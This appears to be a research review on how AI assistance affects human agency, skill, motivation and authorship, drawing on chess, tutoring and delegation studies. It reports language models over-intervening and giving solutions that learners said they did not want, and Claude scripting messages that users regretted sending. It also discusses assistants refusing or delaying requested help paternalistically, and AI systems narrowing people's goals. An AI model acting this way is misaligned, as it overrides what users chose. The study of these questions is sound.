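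These rates compare the trained assistant with a random one, so they include cases where the bystander was no worse off than with no assistant at all. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was, while a random assistant would sometimes have moved it. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment by omission. In other layouts, the assistant did real harm, for example by stopping on the bystander's goal.

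Training the assistant to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user then achieved less. The same trade-off will arise for an assistant that serves one person whenever two people want something only one can have, and a designer has to decide how much of the user's success to give up for the other person's sake.

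### How much to say

Most people who are stuck want some help, but too much can take the task away from them. *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (Wilson, 2022) describes a robot that tries to give only as much help as a person needs. It listens for words that suggest a request and watches where the person looks. Someone who glances back and forth between the robot and the task probably wants to know if the last step was right. The robot uses these signs to place the person on a five-level scale, from working smoothly, when it should keep quiet, to looking for an answer from somebody else.

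A program called the Hint Engine then plans the remaining steps of the task and chooses a hint for the next one. It has four levels of assistance, taken from a manual for occupational therapists: supportive remarks, indirect verbal hints, direct verbal instructions and gestures. An older woman sorting her pills for the week, for example, would put every pill in the box herself, whatever the level of assistance. The robot might first tell her she is doing well, then ask whether Tuesday looks complete, then tell her that Tuesday needs a white pill, and finally point to the right bottle.

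Wilson doesn't report whether the robot preserves people's autonomy, and says that researchers still need ways to measure this. The signs are also ambiguous, since a person may stare at the robot because it is distracting. The scale doesn't fit every task well either. An assistant can encourage the novelist, ask what a chapter is for, or tell him that the quarrel comes too early, but the written equivalent of pointing to the right bottle would be rewriting the scene.

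Language models tend to move up this scale too fast. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested them as teachers of a simulated student, a small language model that reasoned step by step. The teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could wait or step in once with a message. The study compared four models with 25 people who saw the same reasoning on 30 brain teasers.

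| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Average point at which they stepped in | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Stepped in when the student would have succeeded alone | 37% | 72% |
| Gave the full solution, as a share of messages | 5.4% | 14.2% |

Another 45 per cent of the models' messages came close to giving the solution, compared with 30 per cent of the people's messages. People sometimes did no more than confirm that the student was on the right track, which the models never did. Across brain teasers, mathematics and debugging, about a quarter of the models' interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and about 5 per cent did the reverse. The interventions did not reliably help the student with a new problem of the same kind.

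The simulated student solved only 14 per cent of the full set of brain teasers unaided, so a teacher who expected it to fail was usually right. When Teo and colleagues showed the models the student's complete reasoning and whether the answer was correct, the models never stepped in on brain teasers that the student had solved. This suggests that they interfered partly because they couldn't tell how the attempt would end. Telling them to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference. The models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may interfere less. A simulated student also can't feel annoyed at losing the chance to solve a puzzle, so the experiment is better evidence of how models teach than of how people would react.

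### Help on demand

Giving help only on request spares a learner unwanted hints, but he may learn less if he can ask at any time. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested on-demand help with more than 200 chess club members, who trained on an app for 12 weeks. Everyone got an alert when there was an especially good move to find, and feedback after playing. Half, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move at any time. Players with the button improved by 30 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for those without it, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*.

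Students with the button played better during training but worse when the researchers took it away. The harm came from using it in positions that were hard but within the student's ability, while using it in trivial or hopelessly difficult positions did little harm. Students with the button also completed 24 per cent fewer training games, and many said using it made them feel they had accomplished less. Yet they pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times in the last. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the skill gap was still there weeks after the training ended.

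The articles present this as a lesson about who controls the help, but the two groups also received different kinds of help. According to the researchers' website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the automatic alerts told students only that a good move existed, while the button showed them the move. Students might have learned just as much from a button that produced another alert. Separating the two explanations would require one group that could request alerts but not moves, and another that was shown moves automatically.

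Either way, the experiment counts against assuming that giving people more options always helps them more. The button gave students more influence over each game, since it let them find strong moves they would otherwise have missed, and they didn't have to press it. But it left them with less influence over later games, when they had to find the moves themselves. An assistant that measured empowerment only a few moves ahead would have given them the button, while one that looked a year ahead and took into account how people learn might have withheld it.

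The button can also spoil a game that teaches nothing, if the player wants to win by his own play. One student told the researchers, "I want to think for myself, not use the button." This student might have liked a way to remove it.

### Making people wait

Knowledge at Wharton suggests that a tutor could make students wait 30 seconds for a hint, or limit the number of hints per session. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in an experiment with logic puzzles that people asked for more help when it cost them less. Those who asked for help did worse after it stopped, although they may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with. The paper recommends that designers have people try first, delay the help or give only part of a hint.

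Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, doubt that superficial changes will be enough and argue that AI systems should aim to support people's long-term abilities. Evidence on coaching people to ask for help better is mixed. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a system that guides learners in when and how to ask an AI for help. Learners who used it reported no more change in their ability to manage their own learning than learners who didn't. Several still liked it, and one valued "the middle ground, where I do not have to stay stuck".

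A delay or a refusal is paternalistic if the assistant imposes it on someone for his own good after he has asked for the answer. That it works is no defence, because paternalism can succeed. The chess app has a better one. Its users were training to improve, and a chess coach who won't name the best move is giving his pupil what the pupil came for. INSEAD Knowledge advises organizations that run AI systems for learning and training to "resist the urge to give users unlimited control", and the same defence covers them when their users have come to learn. It doesn't cover an assistant that people use to get work done. An accountant who wants a spreadsheet finished by noon hasn't asked for training, and an assistant that gives her hints instead is overriding her choice. (If her employer wants its staff to keep their skills, it can set that as a condition of the job, but then the restriction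 is for the employer's benefit and should be presented that way.)

The charge is much weaker if the person arranged the refusal. Suppose a chess student asks the app in the first week to hide the button during training games. In the twelfth week he is losing and wants it back, and the app refuses, reminding him of his request. It is carrying out a decision he made about exactly this situation. Even if that decision has no special authority over what he decides now, he foresaw that he would want the button when he was losing, so wanting it now doesn't show that he has changed his mind. But if he has given up competitive chess and only wants to see how the game could have gone, he didn't foresee this situation, and the app should let him out of the arrangement.

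How hard it should be to get out of such an arrangement depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the novelist asks the assistant at one in the morning to write his ending, and the probability that he still wants to write the book himself is 0.76. If he does, refusing leaves him 3 units better off than if the assistant wrote the ending at once. If he doesn't, a permanent refusal leaves him 9 units worse off, so the average gain is only 0.76 × 3 − 0.24 × 9 = 0.12. If the assistant refuses only until the next day, and the delay leaves him 1 unit worse off if he has changed his mind, the average gain is 0.76 × 3 − 0.24 × 1 = 2.04. This assumes that a night's sleep is enough for him to know what he wants. If it is, a short delay protects him nearly as well as a permanent refusal and does a ninth of the harm if he has changed his mind.

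Students in the chess experiment had no way to lock the button. They knew they were overusing it, so many might have accepted a lock, but only another experiment could show that. A lock also fails if the student opens another chess program, and a lock on an AI assistant has the same weakness, since almost everyone now has several to choose from. It may still be enough for people who want to resist and need only a moment to remember why.

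Who arranged the refusal also matters. A school may reasonably have a tutor withhold answers from a twelve-year-old, but if the novelist's wife tells the assistant not to write his book for him, she is imposing her wishes on an adult. An assistant that refuses should say so. If it pretended it couldn't find the best move, the student would lose the chance to object, and might trust it less when it really didn't know.

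### What developers tell their models to do

A general-purpose assistant may help both a student and an accountant when neither has said much about what they want, so its developer has to write rules that suit both. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that people will rely on Claude for some tasks they can't do themselves, and judges that reliance by whether they would endorse it on reflection. It notes that only some people who ask for help with code want to learn to program. It also tells Claude to respect people's right to make the decisions that are theirs to make.

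The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, state that a model should follow people's instructions and reasonably address what those instructions imply, without overstepping.

The two approaches agree when a person's purpose is clear. If a user writes that he is teaching himself to program and wants to know why a loop fails, a model following either document should explain the fault and let him repair it. If another user needs the same loop working before a meeting, the model should repair it for her. Doing it herself might make her a better programmer, but she hasn't asked for that, and she would probably endorse relying on the model if she thought about it.

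What people ask for can differ from what they would endorse on reflection. The chess students gave a clear instruction each time they pressed the button, and a model that followed it would reveal the move. But the students also knew they were pressing the button too often, so a model guided by what they would endorse on reflection has a reason to offer a hint first.

Anthropic's test therefore protects learners better, but it requires the model to judge what a person would think on reflection, and a model that judges badly will lecture people who only wanted an answer. A model that only follows instructions avoids this, but for some people it will do things they wanted to do themselves. Users can make either approach work better by saying at the start which parts of the task to leave to them.

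## Whether assistance that raises welfare crowds out agency

A person who decides about each offer of help separately can have good reason to accept every one and still end up worse off from accepting them all.

Suppose a woman buys a small hotel because she has always wanted to run one. Running it takes 100 tasks a week, from answering guests' emails to planning the menu. An assistant can do any of them, and each task she hands over makes her 0.25 better off, because it saves her time and the assistant does the work well. In return she gives up some of the value of running the hotel herself. Let s be the share of the tasks she still does, and let that value be 40√s, which is 40 when she does everything and 0 when she does nothing. Her total is then

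25(1 − s) + 40√s.

When she hands over the first task, s falls from 1 to 0.99 and she loses about 0.20. She gains 0.25, so she is right to accept. But she loses more on each further task than on the one before.

| Tasks handed over | Loss from the most recent one | Her total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 40.05 |
| 36 | 0.25 | 41 |
| 64 | 0.33 | 40 |
| 91 | 0.65 | 34.75 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 25 |

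She should stop handing over tasks when one more would lose her as much as it gains. That happens where 20/√s = 25, so s is 0.64. With 36 tasks handed over, her total is 41, slightly better than the 40 she has with no help. After 64 tasks she is back at 40, and after 100 she has 25.

An assistant that assumes every task causes a loss of 0.20, as the first does, calculates a net gain of 0.05 each time and never stops. By its calculation, it has raised her total from 40 to about 45.

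The assistant's error was to judge each task as if she were still doing the other 99. If it had recalculated the loss before each task, it would have stopped after 36 and left her with 41 instead of 25. Maximization is not to blame, because the assistant did not maximize anything she cares about.

Even that precaution fails if she uses several assistants. Suppose ten of them look after ten tasks each, and each assumes that she does the other 90 herself. If she did, she would lose 2.05 and gain 2.5 by handing over ten tasks, so each assistant takes all ten and she again ends up with 25.

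The result depends on the assumption that each task she gives up is a greater loss to her than the last. This is plausible for someone who wants to run a hotel. She will hardly miss handling one email when she has a hundred tasks, but the last few tasks are all that distinguish her from an absentee owner. If she lost the same 0.20 with every task, she should hand over all of them.

Some people lose the most when they hand over the first task. A purist who wants to do the whole job unaided might value doing a share s of it himself at 20s² instead of 40√s. He would then lose 0.40 by handing over one task, so an assistant that judged tasks one at a time would never take any on. Yet his total would be 25 if the assistant did everything, compared with 20 if he did everything himself. Judging tasks separately can therefore leave people with too little help as well as too much.

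Some evidence suggests that people do best with a moderate amount of help. *Too much, too little, or just right?* reports two experiments in which eudaimonic well-being (a sense of purpose and growth, as opposed to pleasure) was higher when people and an AI shared the work than when either did most of it. But the experiments compared broad ways of dividing work, so they can't show how the loss of well-being grows with each task people give up.

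### Whether an AI that does what people intend would still deplete their agency

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that people would gradually lose control of their lives even to an AI that did exactly what they intended. They use "agency" to mean that a person will have many worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and will be able to achieve them.

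Mitelut and colleagues point out that an AI can change what people intend. An AI that looks for actions people will approve of can succeed by solving their problems, or by making their goals simpler and their behaviour easier to predict. Because simple goals are easier to satisfy, the researchers expect AI systems to drift toward the second approach, even if the systems never seek power. They don't expect people to notice, because people can feel in control when they aren't.

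They illustrate this with a simulated person who chooses 10,000 times among four options with the same average reward. When only random events changed how much the person valued each option, all four stayed in use. Then they added an AI that recommended whichever option it estimated the person valued most, and each recommendation made that option slightly more attractive. Although this influence was 1/200 as strong as the random events, one option eventually crowded out the other three. Random changes largely cancel out, but 10,000 changes in the same direction, each 1/200 the size, add up to 50 full-sized ones.

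The simulation shows that a truthful AI that knows what someone values can still narrow what that person does. It doesn't show that the person is worse off, because the simulated person collected more reward with the AI than without it. The researchers also built the influence of recommendations on values into the simulation.

A defender of maximization can reply that a complete utility function already includes the loss, much as Russell argued about autonomy. In the hotel example, the term 40√s accounts for it, and an assistant that includes this term stops at 36 tasks.

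Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that agency must be a separate goal with its own priority. Their AI would add two scores for each action, one for how far people would approve of it and one for its effects on everybody's future goals. It would apply a penalty whenever a goal became harder to achieve, possibly one too large for any economic gain to offset. But they concede in a footnote that ordinary alignment would be enough if it included preserving people's long-term agency. Both sides therefore accept that a utility function could account for the loss, but they disagree about whether the functions people actually build will do so.

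The separate goal has problems of its own. If the hotel assistant treated every task the owner stopped doing as a loss of agency, a heavy enough penalty would keep it from helping her at all. Mitelut and colleagues multiply the remaining value of a damaged goal by a penalty factor, so a goal that loses all its value incurs no penalty, because the product is zero. Penalizing the size of the drop would fix this. They also want AI systems, rather than people, to make more and more of these assessments, so protecting people's agency would mean taking another judgement away from them.

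Their argument is more persuasive against assistants that learn from people's approval. The hotel owner may not notice what she is losing until she has few tasks left. In that case, the assistant can learn very little about the rest from her approval of the first 36.

Her values may also change. Suppose that after a year of help she cares half as much about running the hotel herself, so that 40√s becomes 20√s. Her best choice is now to hand over 84 tasks. This is worth 29 to her by her new values, compared with 20 for doing everything herself. It is worth only 37 by her old values, less than the 40 she started with. The assistant could include her agency in its calculations at every step and still bring her to this point. Someone has to decide which of her values count, as with the novelist who might outgrow his ambition.

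### Skill and persistence

The hotel example combines three losses that can occur separately. Someone who hands over a task may become less able to do it (a loss of skill) or less willing to do it or similar tasks (a loss of motivation). She also hasn't done the task herself, which is a loss of authorship if she wanted to do it. A chef with thirty years' experience who lets an AI plan tonight's menu won't forget how to plan one, and she may be keen to plan tomorrow's, but she isn't the author of tonight's.

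Researchers have measured skill most directly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues report three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5, while the others had no AI at any stage. GPT-5 already had the solution to every fraction problem and would give it to anyone who asked. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

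| Final three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The differences in problems solved were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to moderate. The differences in skipping were 0.27, 0.10 and 0.42, and the one in the second experiment was not statistically significant.

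The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers, so more of them stayed in the AI group than in the control group. In the second experiment, the researchers selected participants using a test given before the AI was available, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

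How people used the AI also seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with access said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as those without AI. The groups had performed similarly before the AI appeared. But people chose how to use it, so the difference may come partly from the people themselves.

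All this happened within about a quarter of an hour, and nobody tested participants again later. The people without AI also got more practice, so the experiments measure skill that the AI users failed to gain as well as any skill they lost. Skipping is a rather weak measure of persistence, because wrong answers carried no penalty and didn't affect anyone's pay. People who give up on a fraction problem in a study might still persist with a goal of their own, such as writing a novel.

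Longer studies of learners have found similar results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who could use GPT-4 freely did 48 per cent better in maths practice but 17 per cent worse in an exam without it. The paper also analyses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them. The chess players who could reveal the best move also improved less over 12 weeks than those who couldn't.

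Whether a lost skill matters depends on what the person wanted it for. *Who's in Charge?* points out that people who can no longer navigate by the stars have lost no power over their lives if they have GPS. This is true of most travellers, but not of a sailor who wanted to steer by the stars across the ocean.

### Motivation after the AI has gone

In an article reprinted as the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, Wu and colleagues describe four studies, with more than 3,500 participants, of what happens when people stop using AI and move to another task. Participants did ordinary office tasks, such as brainstorming, drafting an email or, as Fortune (2025) reports, writing a performance review for a subordinate. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a different one alone. Across the studies, their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake)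 fell by an average of 11 per cent, and their boredom rose by 20 per cent. Both stayed fairly steady among people who worked without AI throughout.

The AI improved the work, making performance reviews, for example, longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. Wu and colleagues think it also removed the demanding parts that make such tasks interesting, so the next task felt dull by comparison. The studies relied on participants' own reports of their motivation, and they don't show whether it recovered by the next morning or whether daily users get used to the change.

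People's sense of control fell while they worked with the AI and returned when they worked alone, even as their interest dropped. This suggests that motivation and the feeling of being the author are different, and that an assistant could restore one without the other.

In another experiment, reported in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues gave AI to professional illustrators. The AI helped them make quick progress at first but sharply reduced how much further effort improved the picture. An illustrator who stops early in this situation may be as motivated as ever but see that another hour won't help much. Her work may still turn out worse than it would have been without the AI.

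Wu and colleagues advise companies to let AI produce a first outline and have people refine it. But *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that people who were passive in the early stages of creative work could be less satisfied and produce worse results, and that the effect might be greater for stronger writers. A manager who only refines the AI's outline may remain interested in the job, but if she wanted to write the review herself, the AI has already done an important part of it.

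In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), 274 people supervised simulated drones through ten critical situations. An AI recommended one, two, four or all six of the possible actions, and participants could choose only from those. People who had only one option performed better, because the AI was always right, but they felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful. Both effects grew as the session went on, which gives some support to the idea that losses add up. However, the restriction stayed the same throughout, so the experiment shows that a constant loss can feel worse with time, not that each additional task causes a greater loss.

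### Messages and decisions that people hand over

Outside the laboratory, people also hand over things that most would expect to do themselves. *Who's in Charge?* used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. In one category, people largely delegated actions that express their values, such as deciding what to say to a partner.

In some of these, Claude wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, or more. It supplied the exact wording and emojis, and told people how many hours to wait before sending the next message. Users asked what to say, accepted the text with few or no changes, and came back for the next instruction. Others used such scripts for break-ups, job interviews and legal documents.

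Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. In about one conversation in 5,500, someone appeared to have acted on the AI's words against their own values. Some people had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, since few people return to the same conversation to complain. The classifications are also imperfect, and the researchers couldn't follow anyone across conversations, so the study can't show whether people handed over more to the AI over time.

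*Who's in Charge?* found that users rated potentially disempowering conversations more highly than usual, but gave ratings well below average when they had already acted on the AI's words and shown signs of regret. The low ratings are partly a matter of definition, because regret was one of the signs used to identify these cases. Still, the finding is consistent with the worry that people approve of such help before they find out how it harms them.

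Developers often train assistants with a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer. The study tested one on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Claude produced up to 32 answers to each prompt, and the study kept the one the preference model scored highest. Selecting answers this way barely changed how often they were disempowering. In this test, at least, the model's scores hardly reflected the loss of agency that a complete utility function is supposed to count.

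The study did not measure authorship. By its definition, a script that perfectly expresses a man's values does him no harm. But if he wanted to find his own words for the woman he loves, the script defeats that goal however well it fits him. One can infer that this happens to some people who delegate such messages, and those who say "it wasn't me" come close to reporting it, but many others may only have wanted a reply. Studies in which writers rate how much an AI-assisted text is theirs come closer to measuring authorship, although a feeling of ownership can be mistaken.

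Researchers can also study the problem by testing the assistants. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that the researchers think support human agency, with 500 simulated requests for each behaviour. A language model marked the answers.

| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respecting a user's unusual values | 42% |
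| Correcting misinformation | 40% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39% |
| Encouraging learning | 34% |
| Keeping social boundaries | 33% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24% |

The learning test comes closest to an authorship goal, because the simulated users asked for guidance and said they didn't want the answer. A typical response explained every step and then gave the answer. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 62 per cent. The users had stated their goal, so the models' failure wasn't in recognizing it.

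The test about important decisions is harder to interpret. Simulated users asked the model to make a decision for them, such as whether to leave a job. They said they would act on its answer and gave reasons for wanting it to choose, such as stress. A model scored well if it declined. Declining may protect someone who would regret delegating the decision, but is paternalistic towards someone who has thought about it and would rather not choose.

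People disagree about which responses support agency. When 468 people marked a sample of them, individuals' agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. The language model agreed moderately with the people's average (0.58).

Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against trying to maximize the scores. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their scores didn't improve steadily with each generation. The newest ones asked far more clarifying questions, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13 per cent on keeping social boundaries, compared with around 90 per cent for earlier Claude models. The benchmark covers only single replies to simulated users, so any effect on a real person's skill, motivation or authorship has to be inferred.

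### People who feel more capable

In a study of 51 people who used AI daily, participants most often said that AI had made them better able to shape their own lives. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the study in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. It took place in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. Participants recorded examples of their AI use, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices.

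An American who needed to fix a door but didn't know what a part was called showed ChatGPT a photograph. A father in Singapore learned enough about autism services to judge whether his son's clinicians were competent. A woman who used AI to draft emails and prepare for meetings believed this had led to more respect from colleagues and higher pay.

These gains differ because the man with the door still had a repair to do, while the woman's AI wrote some of her emails. But she doesn't seem to have wanted to write emails for their own sake. If the emails helped her career, she gained agency in Mitelut and colleagues' sense, because she could now achieve more of her goals.

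The perceived gains outweighed serious failures. One business owner's chatbot promised several times to finish a presentation for investors, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot. She felt it had taken her from 60 per cent of her potential to more than 80, and she credited it with helping her leave a religious cult.

People whose lives were unstable reported the largest gains. One woman who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends said AI had helped her improve her health and leave her partner. By contrast, a young man in the semiconductor industry who had long felt in charge of his life used AI only to look things up and noticed no change. Some people with little self-confidence did worse. One woman believed anything ChatGPT produced would be better than her own work, so she kept revising emails with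 it and then blamed herself for wasting time.

Participants also worried about losing abilities. A data analyst who had been delighted with AI's help caught himself wanting to ask it for a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb". Few participants felt that AI had given them more influence over the labour market, government or AI itself.

This evidence has limits too. Google paid for the study, and several of the researchers work there. They deliberately chose people who already used AI every day, so anyone who had felt diminished by it and given it up was unlikely to be included. The researchers measured what participants believed about their agency, and Beacock and colleagues themselves warn that some of the gains may be illusory or may weaken people's abilities later.

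But the hotel example fixes the number of tasks at 100, and the interviews suggest that a person who saves time may use it for things she couldn't do before. One woman in Singapore used the time AI saved her to take two-hour lunches with her colleagues, which no AI could have done for her. Suppose the hotel owner hands over 36 tasks and starts 36 new ones that she does herself. If she values the number of tasks she does herself, she keeps the full 40 and adds 9 for the help, for a total of 49 before counting what the new tasks produce.

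Other research finds that AI can increase motivation. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* links AI use to feeling better at work, because people find the work more meaningful and engaging. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* finds a moderate connection between working with AI and job engagement, which it explains by meaningful work and confidence in one's creativity. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites a meta-analysis and several experiments in which students became more motivated with AI.

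These findings are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, who measured interest in the next task without AI. An employee who always has AI at hand may never experience the drop in interest, but she will if she does some of her work without it, whether by necessity or by choice. The kind of collaboration also matters. The paper on affective well-being cites evidence that employees find work with AI more satisfying when they take part in the decisions and remain accountable for the results.

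### Taking tasks back

The hotel owner doesn't need to know in advance how many tasks it is best to hand over if she can change her mind. She could hand over 60, find that she misses some of them, and take those back. Even if she doesn't care about skill and motivation for their own sake, they matter because they determine how hard it is to take tasks back.

Suppose she has handed over everything and has a total of 25. If she could resume tasks without effort, she would take back 64 and reach 41. But if relearning a task takes effort worth 0.25, she gives up 0.50 for each task she resumes, because she also loses the assistant's help. She would then take back only 16 tasks and reach 33. That would be a sensible choice, but anyone who looked only at it would conclude that she was happy for the assistant to run most of her hotel.

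To prevent this, an assistant can occasionally show her everything she has handed over, including to other assistants if she is willing to share that, and ask whether she likes the arrangement as a whole. Asking about the next email can't reveal whether she does. The assistant can also suggest that, while she decides, she keep doing a few tasks of each kind, such as planning the menu one night a week, so that she is still able to do the others if she wants them back.
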